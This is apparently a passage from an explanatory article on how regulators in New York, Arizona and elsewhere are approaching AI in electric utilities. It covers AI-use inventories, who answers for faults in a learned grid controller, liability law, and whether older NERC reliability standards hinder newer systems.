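New York's Public Service Commission has started by asking utilities what AI they use, in an order issued on 17 September (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The "growing dependency" is the utilities' increasing reliance on AI for everyday operations. The commission warned that AI systems can invent facts, leak private data, suffer cyberattacks and show "functional brittleness", which could affect safety and reliability. These concerns overlap with the joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which also mentions models that drift over time.

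The main finding so far is that the regulator knows little about how much the state's utilities use AI in their operations. Its order says the extent "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive. The order lists examples such as predicting outages and electricity use, analysing drone images of vegetation and freeing up capacity for large new customers. None of these uses involves AI controlling grid equipment by itself.

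The order requires each utility to list every use of AI and disclose its policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year, with the first filings due in 60 days, and state whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI.

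An inventory is a sensible start, because a regulator can't inspect systems it doesn't know about. But the type of model is a poor guide to the danger, a weakness the suppliers' bright line shares. The commission would learn more if it also asked whether each system acts in closed loop, what its worst action could cause and what takes over when it fails. The order also defines AI very broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. Read literally, that includes the handwritten fallback rule.

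Arizona has begun with more emphasis on the benefits of AI. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) announced a docket in March on using AI to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably. The docket covers integrating AI into the daily operation of plants and distribution systems, which is closer to closed-loop control than most of New York's examples.

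### Who answers for a failure

Several parties may contribute to a failure, and it is fairest to start by asking who could have prevented it. The table applies this question to faults in the invented network.

| Fault | Who could best have prevented it | Record that would show this |
|---|---|---|
| The network returns +1 at 1.045, although the vendor guaranteed it would not | Vendor | The proof or test report for those weights |
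| The gate's band is too wide because nobody repeated the analysis | Utility | The change log and the original calculation |
| One stuck meter misleads the controller and the gate | Utility, if it chose to share the meter | Readings from an independent meter |
| An operator bypasses the gate against instructions | Operator, unless managers had tolerated it | The times of this and earlier bypasses |

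These judgements need records that most utilities lack, according to the expert who spoke to Wilden. Without a record of the exact readings, version and command, the vendor can blame a bad meter and the utility can blame the network, but neither can prove its claim.

An operator can fairly be held responsible only for steps they can see and stop. But operators are easy to blame because they were there. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. If the invented controller sticks at +1, an operator may have only 20 seconds to stop it, and assigning them final responsibility doesn't give them more time. Tami Wilson, the finance chief of the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper, told reporters that her company would automate routine work and leave accountability with human operators.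 The company also plans to let AI agents carry out multi-step processes, but Utility Dive reports that it declined to say which ones.

Regulators often place legal duties on the utility because it holds the licence or serves the customers under their authority, while a software vendor may be in another country. The utility also decides where to install the controller, which meters it reads and when to override it. After the 2003 blackout, GE corrected its alarm software, but only FirstEnergy could trim the trees near its lines and require its support staff to warn the operators. If the law let the utility pass its duties to a supplier, nobody would be responsible for how the parts work together.

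This arrangement may make the utility responsible for something it can't inspect. The vendor knows how it trained the network and may have seen the same error at another customer. The contract should therefore give the utility the test evidence, prompt notice of faults found elsewhere and a guarantee that the version won't change without its agreement. Aviation regulators also approve the manufacturer's design directly, which works well when hundreds of identical aircraft fly the same software. Electricity networks differ more from one another, but if a vendor sells one controller to forty utilities, they also share the risk of a fault in it, and a regulator that examines each utility separately could miss that risk.

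Regulation matters partly because injured people can't always recover their losses in court. During New York City's 1977 blackout, a tenant fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. In 1985, the state's highest court ruled that he could not sue Consolidated Edison for the fall, because the landlord was the customer for the building's shared areas. The court wanted to limit the number of claims against the utility, although a jury in another case had found the company grossly negligent in the same blackout.

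New European product liability rules will move some responsibility to suppliers of software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective controller will be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still show that the defect caused the injury.

### Whether old standards block useful systems

Companies that want to use newer technology complain that they have to satisfy rules written for older equipment, and they are right about some of the CIP standards. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) says these standards are largely based on operational technology from two decades ago and tie compliance to particular hardware. That makes them hard to apply to software running on rented computers that change from hour to hour. NERC is considering standards that set objectives and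 give companies more freedom in how to meet them.

The usual reply is that the old rules record lessons from earlier failures. The 2003 blackout supports this. NERC's reliability standards were voluntary then, and Congress passed a law in 2005 to make such standards mandatory. One of the later standards, TOP-010, requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software has failed, a warning FirstEnergy's staff never received. That rule would be just as useful in a control room that used neural networks.

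The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different kinds of rule. Some rules apply whatever the technology, such as requirements to warn operators of a failed alarm, keep protective layers independent or respond before a deadline. Others specify particular hardware or forbid AI by name, and these may exclude a system that would prevent more accidents than it causes. The complaint about such rules is strongest where conventional software can't do a task, such as recognising a person on a railway line from a camera image.

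For most control functions, existing rules are less restrictive than their critics claim. ENEOS Materials has run its learned controller for more than four years with the plant's alarms and interlocks still in place, and the Nagano model has been in service since 2023. Both have been useful without replacing a certified safety function.

Objective-based rules are also harder for regulators to apply. An inspector can check in minutes whether a company installed the specified device, but needs much more time and expertise to judge whether an unfamiliar design protects people equally well. In the Nimrod safety case, that judgement went badly wrong even though several organisations took part. A regulator that lacks such expertise should keep the specific rule as the default and grant exceptions to companies that can show how else they will prevent the failure the rule was written to prevent.
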